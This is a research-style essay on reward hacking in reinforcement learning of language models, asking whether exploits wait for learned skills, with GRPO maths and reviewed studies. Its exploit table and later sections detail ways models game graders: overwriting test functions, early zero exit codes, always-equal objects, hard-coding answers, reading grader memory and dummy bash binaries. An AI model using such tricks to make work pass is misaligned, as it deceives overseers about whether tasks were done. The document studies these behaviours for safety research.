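# Reward exploits that depend on skills learned during reinforcement learning

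## How reinforcement learning finds an exploit, and what it means for one to need a skill

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, an automatic procedure scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use this method heavily for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The score only approximates what the designers want, because they cannot measure that in full, so training can favour outputs that score well but do the job badly. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a standard example, a system playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

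A system can use some of these exploits from the start of training. Others seem to depend on a skill it has to learn first. For example, a system must be able to write a program that runs before it can write one that tampers with its own tests. The second kind often appears late in training. This may be because these exploits appear when the system learns the skill, in which case their timing would follow competence more closely than the number of training steps, or something else may explain the delay.

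An exploit almost certainly exists somewhere. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two ways of behaving that the functions rank in opposite orders. In their example, a household robot should clean three rooms, each worth one point, but its reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone therefore earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, though it does half as much good. They proved that if every probabilistic way of behaving is available, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only when the two rank all behaviour identically or one of them is constant. No realistic test suite meets that condition. Whether and when training reaches the exploit remains an open question.

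### The parts of a coding task

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained small language models on about a thousand programming puzzles whose scoring had a deliberate flaw. One puzzle gives three integers and asks for the largest number that can be made by joining their binary forms end to end. For 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 30. The prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the solution but does not show its code.

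The model being trained is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible program. A rollout is one program sampled from the policy. The grader is the code that runs the program and assigns the proxy reward, the score that training optimises. Here the grader gives half a point if the program compiles and three more points if it passes either a full hidden test suite or a weaker check. The weaker check is flawed because it runs a run_tests() function that the policy wrote itself. A rollout can therefore earn the full 3.5 points with either a correct solution or a wrong solution and a run_tests() that always passes. The true reward is whether the program passes the hidden suite. It distinguishes these two cases, but the training algorithm never receives it as a separate number.

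An exploit is an output that earns high proxy reward while failing the intended task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) sets numerical thresholds for a similar set-up, where the proxy is the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite. A rollout counts as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the complete suite. A program that passes the incomplete suite and half of the complete one does not count, so the definition distinguishes ordinary bugs from cheating.

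### One update, step by step

Both teams train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each rollout only against other rollouts on the same task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that GRPO first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a paper on mathematical reasoning.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm samples a group of 16 programs for one puzzle, and one of them passes. The group mean is 1/16, or 0.0625. Subtracting it leaves 0.9375 for the program that passed and −0.0625 for each of the others. The algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.242, to get the advantages, +3.87 and −0.26. Finally, it changes the model's parameters to make each token (word fragment) of the passing program more probable, with weight 3.87, and each token of the failing programs less probable, with weight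 0.26.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the program passed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) raises this issue for answers that are right by luck, noting that with pass-or-fail rewards, the weight on each success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. Rarer successes therefore get more weight, whether they come from a lucky guess or an exploit.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive a compact form of the whole update. If k of G rollouts pass, it equals

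√(k(G − k)) / G × (average direction of the passes − average direction of the failures),

where a rollout's direction is the change in parameters that would make it more probable. The multiplier is the same standard deviation that GRPO divides by. It peaks at 0.5 when the group splits evenly, and for one pass in 16 it is 0.242. A single success therefore produces nearly half the largest possible multiplier. Without the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is squared and the same lone success produces less than a quarter of the maximum. The identity is exact for pass-or-fail rewards and a fresh sample, though Bay and Yearick tested its consequences for training only on a toy policy with one parameter per problem.

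When all 16 programs fail, or all pass, the multiplier is zero. Strictly, the advantage is zero divided by zero, but standard implementations set it to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the group contributes nothing. If each rollout passes with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Larger groups make it rarer when p is strictly between 0 and 1, but at p = 0 it always happens. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used modification of GRPO, discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed ones. The extra sampling helps find rare successes, but it does not help when p = 0.

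So an exploit that never succeeds never earns the reward that would reinforce it. Training usually discourages it, because a failed exploit receives a negative advantage when its group contains some honest passes. However, in the scoring used by Deng and colleagues, a failed exploit that compiles still earns half a point. If half the programs in a group compile and none passes, dividing by the spread of the scores gives those that compile an advantage of +1 and the rest −1, the same as in an even split between full passes and failures. Exploit attempts that have never worked can therefore become more common if they compile more often than the alternatives. Training on one puzzle also changes the policy's behaviour on others, so an exploit that works on an easy puzzle can spread to puzzles where it has never worked.

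### Attempt rate and success rate

It helps to split the chance of a successful exploit in two:

chance that a rollout is a successful exploit = attempt rate × success rate.

The attempt rate is the share of rollouts that try the exploit, whether or not it works. The success rate is the share of those attempts that earn the reward. Multiplying the two gives the share of rollouts in which the exploit earns the reward. This is true by definition, but it helps in thinking about exploits. In practice, someone has to decide what counts as an attempt, and learning one thing can change both rates at once.

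Suppose a policy attempts an exploit in 20% of rollouts and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, so that 0.2% of all rollouts succeed. A group of 16 rollouts then has about a 3% chance of containing at least one success. A batch of 256 rollouts, the default in the experiments of Deng and colleagues (16 puzzles, 16 rollouts each), has about a 40% chance, and ten such batches will almost certainly contain one. If the success rate is zero, no batch of any size will contain a success.

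A policy that attempts the exploit in 0.2% of rollouts and always succeeds has the same product of attempt rate and success rate. Logging only successful exploits would not distinguish this policy, which rarely tries the exploit, from the other, which lacks the skill.

Finding a success also doesn't guarantee that the exploit will become more common. Under Bay and Yearick's formula, the update reinforces whatever is more common among the passes than among the failures, so the result depends on how often honest rollouts pass. Suppose 20% of rollouts attempt the exploit and 1% of those attempts succeed. On an easy puzzle where 30% of honest rollouts pass, attempts make up under 1% of the passes and about 26% of the failures, so training makes them less common. On a puzzle so hard that honest rollouts never pass, attempts make up all of the passes and about a fifth of the failures, so training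 makes them more common.

### Strict and soft gates

An exploit has a capability gate if its success rate stays near zero until the policy has learned a particular skill. The gate is strict if the exploit cannot succeed before then, and soft if it can succeed from the start and does so more often as the skill improves.

Whether a gate is strict depends partly on sampling. A language model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so a success rate of exactly zero is an idealisation. However, many training runs cut off the least likely tokens when sampling, which can reduce a tiny probability to zero. In practice, a gate is strict if the run is unlikely to sample a success before the model learns the skill. Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19.3 million rollouts over 325 runs, or about 59,000 per run. In a run of that size, a success with a probability of one in a million per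 rollout would probably never appear, while one with a probability of one in a thousand would appear dozens of times.

This makes it hard to confirm a strict gate from a small sample. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 rollouts for each of these puzzles before training, which is a large sample for the field. An exploit with the 0.2% chance in the example above would still have about a 13% chance of never succeeding in that many rollouts. Not seeing an exploit before training is therefore weak evidence of a gate unless the sample is large compared with the training run that follows.

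Soft gates pose a different difficulty, because they produce the same hacking curve as a behaviour that already works and that training makes more frequent by a small percentage at each step. In both cases, the curve stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure the success rate separately, for instance by asking the policy outright to produce the exploit.

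Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did something close to this. They trained a four-billion-parameter model against a judge model that gave a bonus for one known, irrelevant feature per run, such as particular words, self-praise or a rigid format. Separately, they asked the untrained model for each feature directly, 300 times. It produced the words every time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format 66% of the time. The format exploit also spread most slowly once it had taken hold. This fits a soft gate only loosely, because there was only one format run and even the lowest of these success rates is far from zero, which leaves plenty of successes to reinforce.

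### When an exploit has set in

Onset is the training step at which exploits exceed a stated share of rollouts. It depends considerably on that share and on what counts as an exploit.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step where at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. In the run_tests() puzzles, they count a rollout as a hack if its test function would approve a placeholder answer, even if this earns no reward or the accompanying solution is correct. This measure is therefore close to the attempt rate. In a second set of puzzles, where the cheat is to hard-code the answers to visible examples, they count only successful hacks, meaning rollouts that pass every visible example and none of the hidden tests.

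Beigi and colleagues define the onset of sustained hacking as the first checkpoint at which successful hacks make up at least 25% of rollouts for two evaluations in a row, which happens near step 164. The rate was still only 40% at about step 180, so the one-half threshold would put the onset later than that. A much lower threshold, such as 2% of rollouts, would detect the behaviour sooner but would also produce false positives. Six hacks in a batch of 256 are enough to cross it, and a run with an underlying rate of 1% would do so by chance in about one step in twenty.

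Wang and colleagues show how much the measured onset of an exploit depends on the thresholds used to define it. They compute the onset under 12 pairs of thresholds, one for the gap between the biased and clean rewards and one for how common the shortcut is among high-scoring outputs, and report the most frequent onset and the full range. The range is steps 478 to 492 for self-praise on an instruction-following dataset, and steps 301 to 443 for the rigid format. A claim that some skill appeared fifty steps before the exploit would therefore be meaningful for self-praise but would mean very little for the rigid format, since the choice of thresholds alone can move that onset by 142 steps.

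Counting failed attempts matters most when testing for a capability gate. If a policy tries an exploit for a hundred steps before it can carry it out, a measure based on attempts dates the onset a hundred steps earlier than one based on successes. Researchers would expect this interval if a capability gate exists, but they can't measure it if they log only one of the two rates.

The amount of search in a training step also depends on the number of rollouts per puzzle. With 64 rollouts per puzzle instead of 16, a step draws 1,024 rollouts, and the exploit with a 0.2% chance per rollout appears in 87% of steps instead of 40%. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per puzzle can make the onset earlier.

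### Four explanations of a late onset

Suppose, then, that exploits are rare for the first few hundred steps of a run and common afterwards. There are four main explanations.

- **A capability gate.** The exploit could not succeed until the policy had learned some skill, so the success rate was what held it back.
- **Slow amplification.** The exploit already succeeded now and then before training began, and the delay is the time that repeated updates needed to multiply a rare behaviour.
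- **Falling returns to honest work.** The exploit was within reach all along but lost the comparison inside each group until honest solutions stopped improving or the tasks became too hard.
- **Missing knowledge or inclination.** The policy had the skill but no information that the flaw existed, or no tendency to use it, so the attempt rate was what held the exploit back.

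## What skills particular exploits need

A capability gate can explain an exploit's late onset only if the exploit requires something the policy cannot yet do. Coding exploits vary widely in the skill they require. Some are a single line that works on every task, while others require an accurate understanding of how the grader runs.

Any exploit requires access, knowledge, skill and reasoning. The environment has to give the policy access to the flaw, for instance by letting submitted code overwrite a test file. The policy has to know that the trick exists, have the skill to carry it out, and reason correctly about what the particular grader fails to check. Practice on the task can build only the skill and the reasoning. Access depends on whoever built the environment, and knowledge comes mostly from pretraining text or the prompt. A policy can also find a trick by chance in a single rollout,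 without gradual improvement. If an exploit appears late only because access or knowledge was missing, the delay isn't a capability gate.

Exploitable tasks are not hard to find, even in published benchmarks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 of them from popular open benchmarks, along with 3,632 recorded attempts in which three frontier models cheated on them.

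For the main coding exploits, roughly in order of difficulty, the requirements look like this:

| Exploit | Access | Knowledge | Skill | Reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit early with a success code | Grader trusts the exit code | Zero means success | One line | Almost none |
| Return an object equal to anything | Grader compares objects directly | Programmers can redefine equality | A few lines | Almost none |
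| Replace the test function | Submitted code can overwrite the tests | The function's name | A function that runs without error | How the grader calls it and what counts as a pass |
| Special-casing | Checked inputs are visible or guessable | The grader checks only some cases | Code that recognises each checked input | Which inputs the grader will use |
| Read answers from the running grader | Answers sit in memory that the program can reach | The language has tools for inspecting memory | Code that finds the right variable | Where and when the grader stores the answers |
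| Mislead a judge model | The judge reads text that the policy wrote | Text can sway a judge | Plausible writing | What this judge overlooks |

### Tricks that work on every task

When a program ends, it passes a number called the exit code to the operating system, and zero conventionally means success. A grader that checks only this number gives full marks to a submission that exits with zero before any test runs. Some graders also count a skipped test as a pass, which a submission can exploit because Python's standard testing library lets a test signal that it should not run.

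The always-equal object takes slightly more code. A test usually checks whether a program's return value equals the expected one. Python lets programmers define what equality means for a new type of object. If a submission returns an object defined as equal to everything, the comparison succeeds whatever the right answer was. The exploit fails when the grader compares printed text, because the grader never compares the object itself.

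None of these tricks depends on the puzzle, so a policy that has written one successfully can write the same text on the next task. The tricks therefore require little skill and depend more on knowledge.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained two Olmo 3 models and two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family on competition programming tasks. The models could cheat by exiting the program early, by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, or by adding a configuration file that changes every result in the test report to "passed". When the prompt described these tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most of the training settings. In another condition, the prompt didn't mention the tricks, but the models had been trained on about 70,000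 synthetic documents describing them before reinforcement learning began. Both Olmo models learned to hack in this condition, but neither GPT-OSS model did, with two runs per model. The GPT-OSS models could evidently write the few lines of code required, so their failure to learn the tricks in this condition isn't evidence that they lacked the skill.

### Replacing the test function

In *Steering RL Training*, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B can write its own run_tests() function, as in Deng and colleagues' puzzles. To exploit this, the model has to guess that the grader will call the function by that name and count the answer as a pass if there is no error.

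That is a fairly small guess. The untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses, which would be about one every four or five steps at 256 rollouts per step. In every run without a countermeasure, it learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. Afterwards it hacked in 79% of responses on the evaluation problems, and in another 14% it wrote its own test function alongside a correct solution. The evaluation used ten other function names, so the model had learned to take the name from the prompt rather than just memorising run_tests().

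The replacement functions varied in how much skill they required. The simplest did nothing, and others printed the test values without checking them. Some contained incorrect test cases that matched the policy's own wrong solution, which works only if the policy can predict what its code will return. Wu and Tang (2026) found in *From Rebound to Remedy* that early rewrites failed because they contained checks that the models' own solutions could not pass. An empty function is easier to write than one with real checks, and it always works. In such cases the policy can already write the code but does not know that the function need not check anything.

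When *Steering RL Training* used a longer prompt explaining that the function checks its cases and raises an error if any fail, the hacking rate after training was only about 21%. This was a single run, but some of the hacking under the shorter prompt may have come from confusion about what the function was for.

### Special-casing and copied answers

In the binary puzzle from Deng and colleagues, a program that returns 30 whenever the input is 1, 2 and 3 passes the check for that input and fails nearly every other. To write it, the policy needs the input and the answer. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of getting them. An agent can copy the worked example in the problem statement, or it can open the file of test cases and copy the expected outputs. Copying the worked example takes no tools but works only if the grader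 checks that example. The file contains exactly what the grader will check, but the policy has to find it. If the policy can see neither, it has to infer which inputs a tester would probably choose.

The policy then has to write code that recognises each checked input and returns the right answer in the right format. It can't repeat memorised text, as it can with the early exit, because the answers for one puzzle don't work on the next. This makes special-casing a better candidate for a gate that opens gradually.

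Special-casing is also harder to measure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned a model on coding problems with deliberately flawed graders. It excluded hard-coded answers from its main analyses because submissions that passed a small test suite this way were often just poor code. Weak code can pass an incomplete test suite by accident, so a rising success rate for special-casing may partly reflect code that has become good enough to pass the easy cases.

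In larger software tasks, the policy can sometimes copy the entire solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that builders of these environments usually copy a public software project with its full history and reset it to the moment before a bug was fixed, so the fix may still be in the history. To find it, the policy has to know that the history exists and which commands search it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that retrieved the fix for a task from the history with one command and then changed the target function. In another environment, a model recovered the code from a parallel source directory and then had to repair the import errors this caused, which takes somewhat more programming skill.

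A copied fix is an odd exploit because the resulting code is correct and would pass even a complete test suite. It fails the intended task only if the designers wanted the policy to work out the solution itself. Skill with search commands also stops helping once the policy can't access the files that contain the fix. *Maco-RL*'s developers removed that access by deleting the revealing history, the leftover copies and the parallel directories.

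### Exploits that need a picture of the grader

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes 26 types of exploit, each with a grader that is vulnerable to it. The easiest is to insert a particular phrase as a comment. One of the hardest works against graders that run the submission first and then compute the expected answer from the same input. For example, if the task is to sort a list of numbers, a submission can empty the list and return an empty list. The grader then sorts the original list, which is now empty, to get the expected answer, and the two results match. The exploit takes only two lines of code, but finding it requires recognising that the submission shares the list with the grader and that the grader will use it again afterwards.

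Another type of exploit targets graders that hold the expected answer in a variable while the submission runs. Python's debugging tools let a program inspect the functions that called it, including their variables. The policy has to know about these tools, work out how many calls separate its code from the grader's, and pick out the right variable. If it gets any of these wrong, the exploit usually earns no reward.

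EleutherAI put a hint in every problem description, and a model could in principle work out the exploit from it. The hint supplies most of the knowledge needed, which makes skill and reasoning easier to see. EleutherAI found that Llama models were much worse than Qwen models at finding exploits, even when the prompt asked for them, so a lack of inclination is a poor explanation for their failures. In its later fine-tuning experiment, the types of exploit that appeared last were generally among the more complicated ones, though this experiment used supervised training on examples of exploits, not reinforcement learning.

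A policy cannot work out a judge model's flaws by reading code, as it can with a test harness. It has to learn what the judge overlooks, which may take little skill. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began to add comments claiming that a simple script involved, say, tree traversal, and the second copied the claim into its label. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model. The system was an evolutionary-style search and not a reinforcement learning run, but the exploit needed no more skill than writing a false description. A place near the bottom of the table therefore reflects the skill needed to fool a careful grader, and something much simpler may fool a careless one.

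### One trick in place of many

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov tried to build environments where a policy would have to think about each task before cheating on it. Earlier studies had generally used one to three exploits that worked on every problem. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 on a mixture of adapted coding environments and new ones that called for more than a handful of different exploits. They gave the models no documents or hints about the exploits, but used a curriculum to encourage exploration and changed the mixture during training as the models mastered some environments faster than others.

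Both models learned to hack reliably and, according to Yudelson and Ivanov, found the first exploits fairly easily. GPT-OSS most often overwrote the test code or data, or read the expected outputs and returned them. Kimi most often wrote the expected outputs directly into its program. Some exploits were specific to one type of task. When asked to write a compression program, for example, a model saved the uncompressed data to a file and returned a short string, and its decompressor then read the file. Before using an exploit, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" or something similar, which Yudelson and Ivanov say is consistent with what Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025. Kimi never announced its exploits this way.

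One of the new environments ran its tests in many different ways, so that no single exploit would work throughout. Overwriting the tests or reading the expected output worked only on some tasks. However, every test was a command that ended with exit code zero if and only if the test succeeded. Both models exploited this by replacing the programs that run such commands, such as bash, with dummies that do nothing and exit with code zero. A task then passed regardless of how its tests worked.

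Writing the dummy program takes almost no coding skill. The hard part is discovering that every test depends on the same few programs, but a policy has to do this only once. It can then reuse the trick without reasoning about the task. The dummy program is therefore about as simple to repeat as the early exit, and it can replace a set of exploits that seemed to need fresh reasoning each time. It did not become the dominant exploit during the run, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with more training. Their experiment shows that a policy can find a simpler substitute for harder exploits, but not that training always leads to the simplest one.

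The trained models were also tested in environments not used in training. They hacked there more often than before training, but unevenly. In one maze task, the model could have searched the file system for the code that computed its reward. It rarely did, but when it did, it exploited the code successfully, so a lack of skill is a poor explanation for the lack of hacking. In other environments, the models misunderstood what would earn reward, which looks more like a failure of reasoning about the grader.

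### Which gate matters

The skill an exploit requires therefore depends on the environment as well as the exploit. Quitting early easily passes a grader that checks only the exit code, but it fails against one that requires a full test report. GPT-OSS 120b is a looser example. Without hints in the prompt, it learned none of the three exploits that Golechha and colleagues left open, yet it found exploits without hints or documents in the environments of Yudelson and Ivanov. The model started with the same coding skill in both studies, but the tasks and training settings differed, so the number of available exploits may not explain the different results.

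When several exploits are available, the easiest one to find largely determines when hacking begins. Suppose a run is long enough to sample a simple exploit dozens of times but probably too short to sample a difficult one at all. If training then makes the simple exploit nearly universal, every sample in most groups passes and those groups contribute nothing to the update, so the policy gains nothing by learning the difficult exploit even after it has acquired the skill. Researchers therefore can't tell from the total hacking rate in such a run whether the difficult exploit required a skill that the policy had to learn first.

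Designers can easily misjudge which exploit is the simplest. Yudelson and Ivanov built one test environment to see whether a model would speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than it was allowed. The trained model cheated, but mainly by doing the long calculations in advance and reusing the results when the grader timed it.

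## The case that exploits wait for skills

A GRPO update treats a successful exploit and a correct solution alike because both count as passes. An exploit is therefore one more task for the policy to learn. If policies learn tasks in order of difficulty, an exploit that combines several skills should appear only after the policy has those skills. This would explain why some exploits appear late, and why they can appear suddenly even while the underlying skills improve smoothly.

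### Why tasks made of several steps come late

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out the mathematics for a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each problem is a chain of L steps, and the network earns a reward only if its final answer is right. It can already carry out any single step, so training only has to teach it to apply the right steps in the right order. Leaving aside lucky guesses, they found that

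success rate ≈ Δ^L,

where Δ is the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one.

At a margin of Δ = 0.5, a 5-step chain succeeds 3% of the time and a 15-step chain about three times in 100,000. At Δ = 0.9, the 5-step chain succeeds 59% of the time and the 15-step chain 21%. In a run of 59,000 rollouts, the average in the experiments of Deng and colleagues, the 15-step chain would succeed about twice at Δ = 0.5 and about 12,000 times at Δ = 0.9. In the full model, longer chains are even harder because their margin is also smaller.

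The strength of the learning signal is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ), so the network learns almost nothing from a chain that almost never succeeds. Short chains succeed often enough to raise Δ, which makes longer chains more likely to succeed. If the lengths in the training mixture increase gradually, the network steadily learns one length after another. If there is a large gap between lengths, the success rate on the longer chains stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. During this plateau, training on short chains keeps improving the network even after its scores on them have stopped rising noticeably. Huang and colleagues saw similar patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. When the lengths were far apart, the models made no visible progress on the longer numbers for long periods, and in some cases never did.

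On this argument, honest tasks are the short chains that prepare a policy for exploits. Reading an answer from a running grader, for example, takes several steps, and ordinary programming puzzles give a policy practice at some of them, such as writing code that runs and returning a value in the right format. Once the policy performs those steps reliably, it is more likely to complete the whole sequence, though the puzzles do little to teach it how to find the answer in the grader's memory.

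Other experiments support the idea that learning easier tasks helps with harder ones. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a three-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on word puzzles. When training began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones only after the model passed 70%, it learned faster and did better on the longest words than when it saw all lengths from the start. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023), a small language model learned a synthetic reasoning skill in 36% fewer steps when its training data also included two prerequisite skills. The prerequisites sped up learning but weren't required, and the experiment used ordinary training on text, not reinforcement learning. For exploits themselves, Beigi and colleagues report that several abilities rose in sequence before sustained hacking began.

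The skill view predicts that simple exploits will appear early in training and complicated ones late. An exploit that is easier than the honest task should be learned before it. In a well-known example, a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp a ball, and people judged its success from video. It learned to hold its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and was probably much easier than one.

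Huang and colleagues assume that a right answer almost always comes from following the intended steps, which excludes shortcuts from their model, so extending their result to exploits is an analogy. Tasks can also be learned in a fixed order for reasons other than difficulty. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a simple model in which every task takes equally long to learn but some are much more frequent than others. The network learns them strictly one after another, starting with the most frequent. An exploit might therefore appear late because few training tasks allow it or because the policy rarely tries it, even if it is no harder to learn than other skills.

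### Larger policies and the blocked ramp

The best-known experiment on capability and reward hacking predates the recent work on coding. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies in four simulated environments, using small networks with no prior knowledge of the world. One policy controlled a few cars in traffic, another set social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, a third gave insulin to a diabetic patient, and a fourth played the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and compared policies of different sizes on each:

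| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did true reward fall as policies grew? | Was the fall sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
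| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell sharply at a particular size, where the policy's behaviour also changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

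In the clearest example, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small policies merged, which slowed the cars already on the highway a little. Larger policies stopped their car on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars, one of them on the ramp. If it merges and everyone then drives at 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it stops and the other 19 keep going at 30, the average is 28.5. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy reward, although the car on the ramp never arrives.

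It is hard to see what skill the smaller policies lacked, even though this looks like a capability threshold. Stopping a car is easier than merging, and a very small network could presumably learn to brake. The smaller policies may have converged on merging without ever reaching the better-scoring alternative. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often produces behaviour well short of the best available, so better optimisation can suddenly lead to a different kind of behaviour. In their example, researchers working with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, found a way of cartwheeling that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

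The COVID policy that ignored political cost fits the skill view better. The larger policy tightened social distancing earlier than the smaller one, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Acting before hospitals fill up requires some ability to anticipate an outbreak, and a larger network could plausibly do this better. The larger policy scored well on health and the economy but imposed restrictions when the public could see little reason for them.

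Model size was the main thing that Pan and colleagues varied. They changed the width and depth of the networks so that the number of parameters differed by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. Since a larger network isn't always more capable, they also tried three other changes, each in one environment:

- In traffic, they rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly constant.
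- In the COVID simulation, they tested more of the population at random, which gave the policy better information about infections. True reward tended to fall slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy reward.
- In Riverraid, they trained the policy for longer. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, and then true reward fell as the proxy reward continued to rise.

The results for finer control and better information are weak evidence for capability gates. If the policies with these advantages had gained the skill to carry out an exploit, their proxy reward should have risen. It barely changed, so they seem to have switched between behaviours that earned about the same proxy reward but differed in how well they served the designers.

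The Riverraid result supports the step-count explanation. The proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, and longer training on it lowered the true reward, while the table above shows no fall with model size. The exploit may still have depended on reaching a certain level of skill, because policies usually become more skilled as they train, and Pan and colleagues did not measure skill separately during training. The result also covers only one proxy in one game, so it does not show how many steps exploits need in general.

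Riverraid is also a small counterexample to the idea that more skill means more hacking. With the shooting penalty, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger policies raised both rewards because they flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. However, some policies exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so it survived without flying.

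Most of these comparisons are between finished policies of different sizes, so they show which policies ended up hacking but not when they started. A large policy might discover the blocked ramp as soon as it learns to drive or long afterwards, and its final score would look the same. Comparisons between language models of different sizes have the same problem. Pan and colleagues did compare two points within a run, one before 1% of training was complete and one when the proxy reward peaked, but two points are too few to show when hacking began. The correlation between proxy and true reward was lower at the later point but still high in most cases.

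### Boxes, ramps and surfing

An older experiment does follow exploits through training. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents were not directly rewarded for using the objects. Before each chase, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move.

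At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build forts by moving boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to push ramps against the forts and jump in. After another 10 million, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. These counts are approximate. In a separate measurement of the default set-up, the agents reached this last stage after 132 million episodes.

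The researchers expected the progression to end there. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing onto the box and riding it to the fort. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and move the box along with itself. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built a fort.

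Box surfing is a good candidate for an exploit built from earlier skills. The seeker has to move a box, climb a ramp and steer towards the fort, and agents had moved boxes and climbed ramps hundreds of millions of episodes earlier. All the agents also shared the same network parameters, so the seekers could use what the hiders had learned about boxes. Another exploit in the same game needed only the ability to run. Pan and colleagues mention that when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers indefinitely.

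But the order of the stages doesn't show that the earlier skills were necessary, because each stage also changed what was worth doing. While the ramps were still near the forts, seekers could use them directly and had little reason to surf. They gained a strong reason only when the hiders began locking the ramps away. This change in incentives could produce the same order even if the seekers had been able to surf from early on. It doesn't explain why surfing then took roughly another 270 million episodes, but neither does a lack of basic skills, because the seekers could already climb ramps. The agents may have needed that time to learn to combine the skills, or to stumble on an unlikely sequence of actions.

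Baker and colleagues tested the agents' basic skills by briefly training policies from all six stages on new tasks, including placing boxes on marked sites and building a shelter around a cylinder. Performance on these two tasks had little relation to stage, and a policy from the first stage, before any use of tools, did about as well as the others. This seems to count against the idea that box-handling skill grew steadily until it made surfing possible, but the test may have missed the relevant skill. The later policies could plainly move boxes precisely in the original game, and OpenAI concluded in its post on the experiment that they had the skill but could not use it in other settings after so little extra training.

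More play did not guarantee the later strategies either. Agents trained with batches a quarter of the default size or smaller never reached the stage of locking ramps away in the episodes allowed. Agents reached only two of the six stages when there were no walls and every object started in a fixed place. They stalled at ramp use when the part of the system that estimates future reward had no information about hidden objects. These results don't identify a missing skill as the cause, because each change could also have made a rare discovery less likely or harder to learn from.

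A variant of the game comes closer to varying the difficulty of one trick. The hiders had to protect food that the seekers were trying to collect, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner before the chase began and walled them in with boxes. The hiders learned this after about 70 billion samples of play when they lost points for going near the walls during the chase, and in half that time without the penalty. When the penalty also applied during preparation, they had to stay away from the walls and push the seekers with a long box, which took twice as long to learn. The trick appeared later when it was more awkward to carry out, as the skill view predicts. But the penalty also made early attempts less rewarding, which could have caused the same delay.

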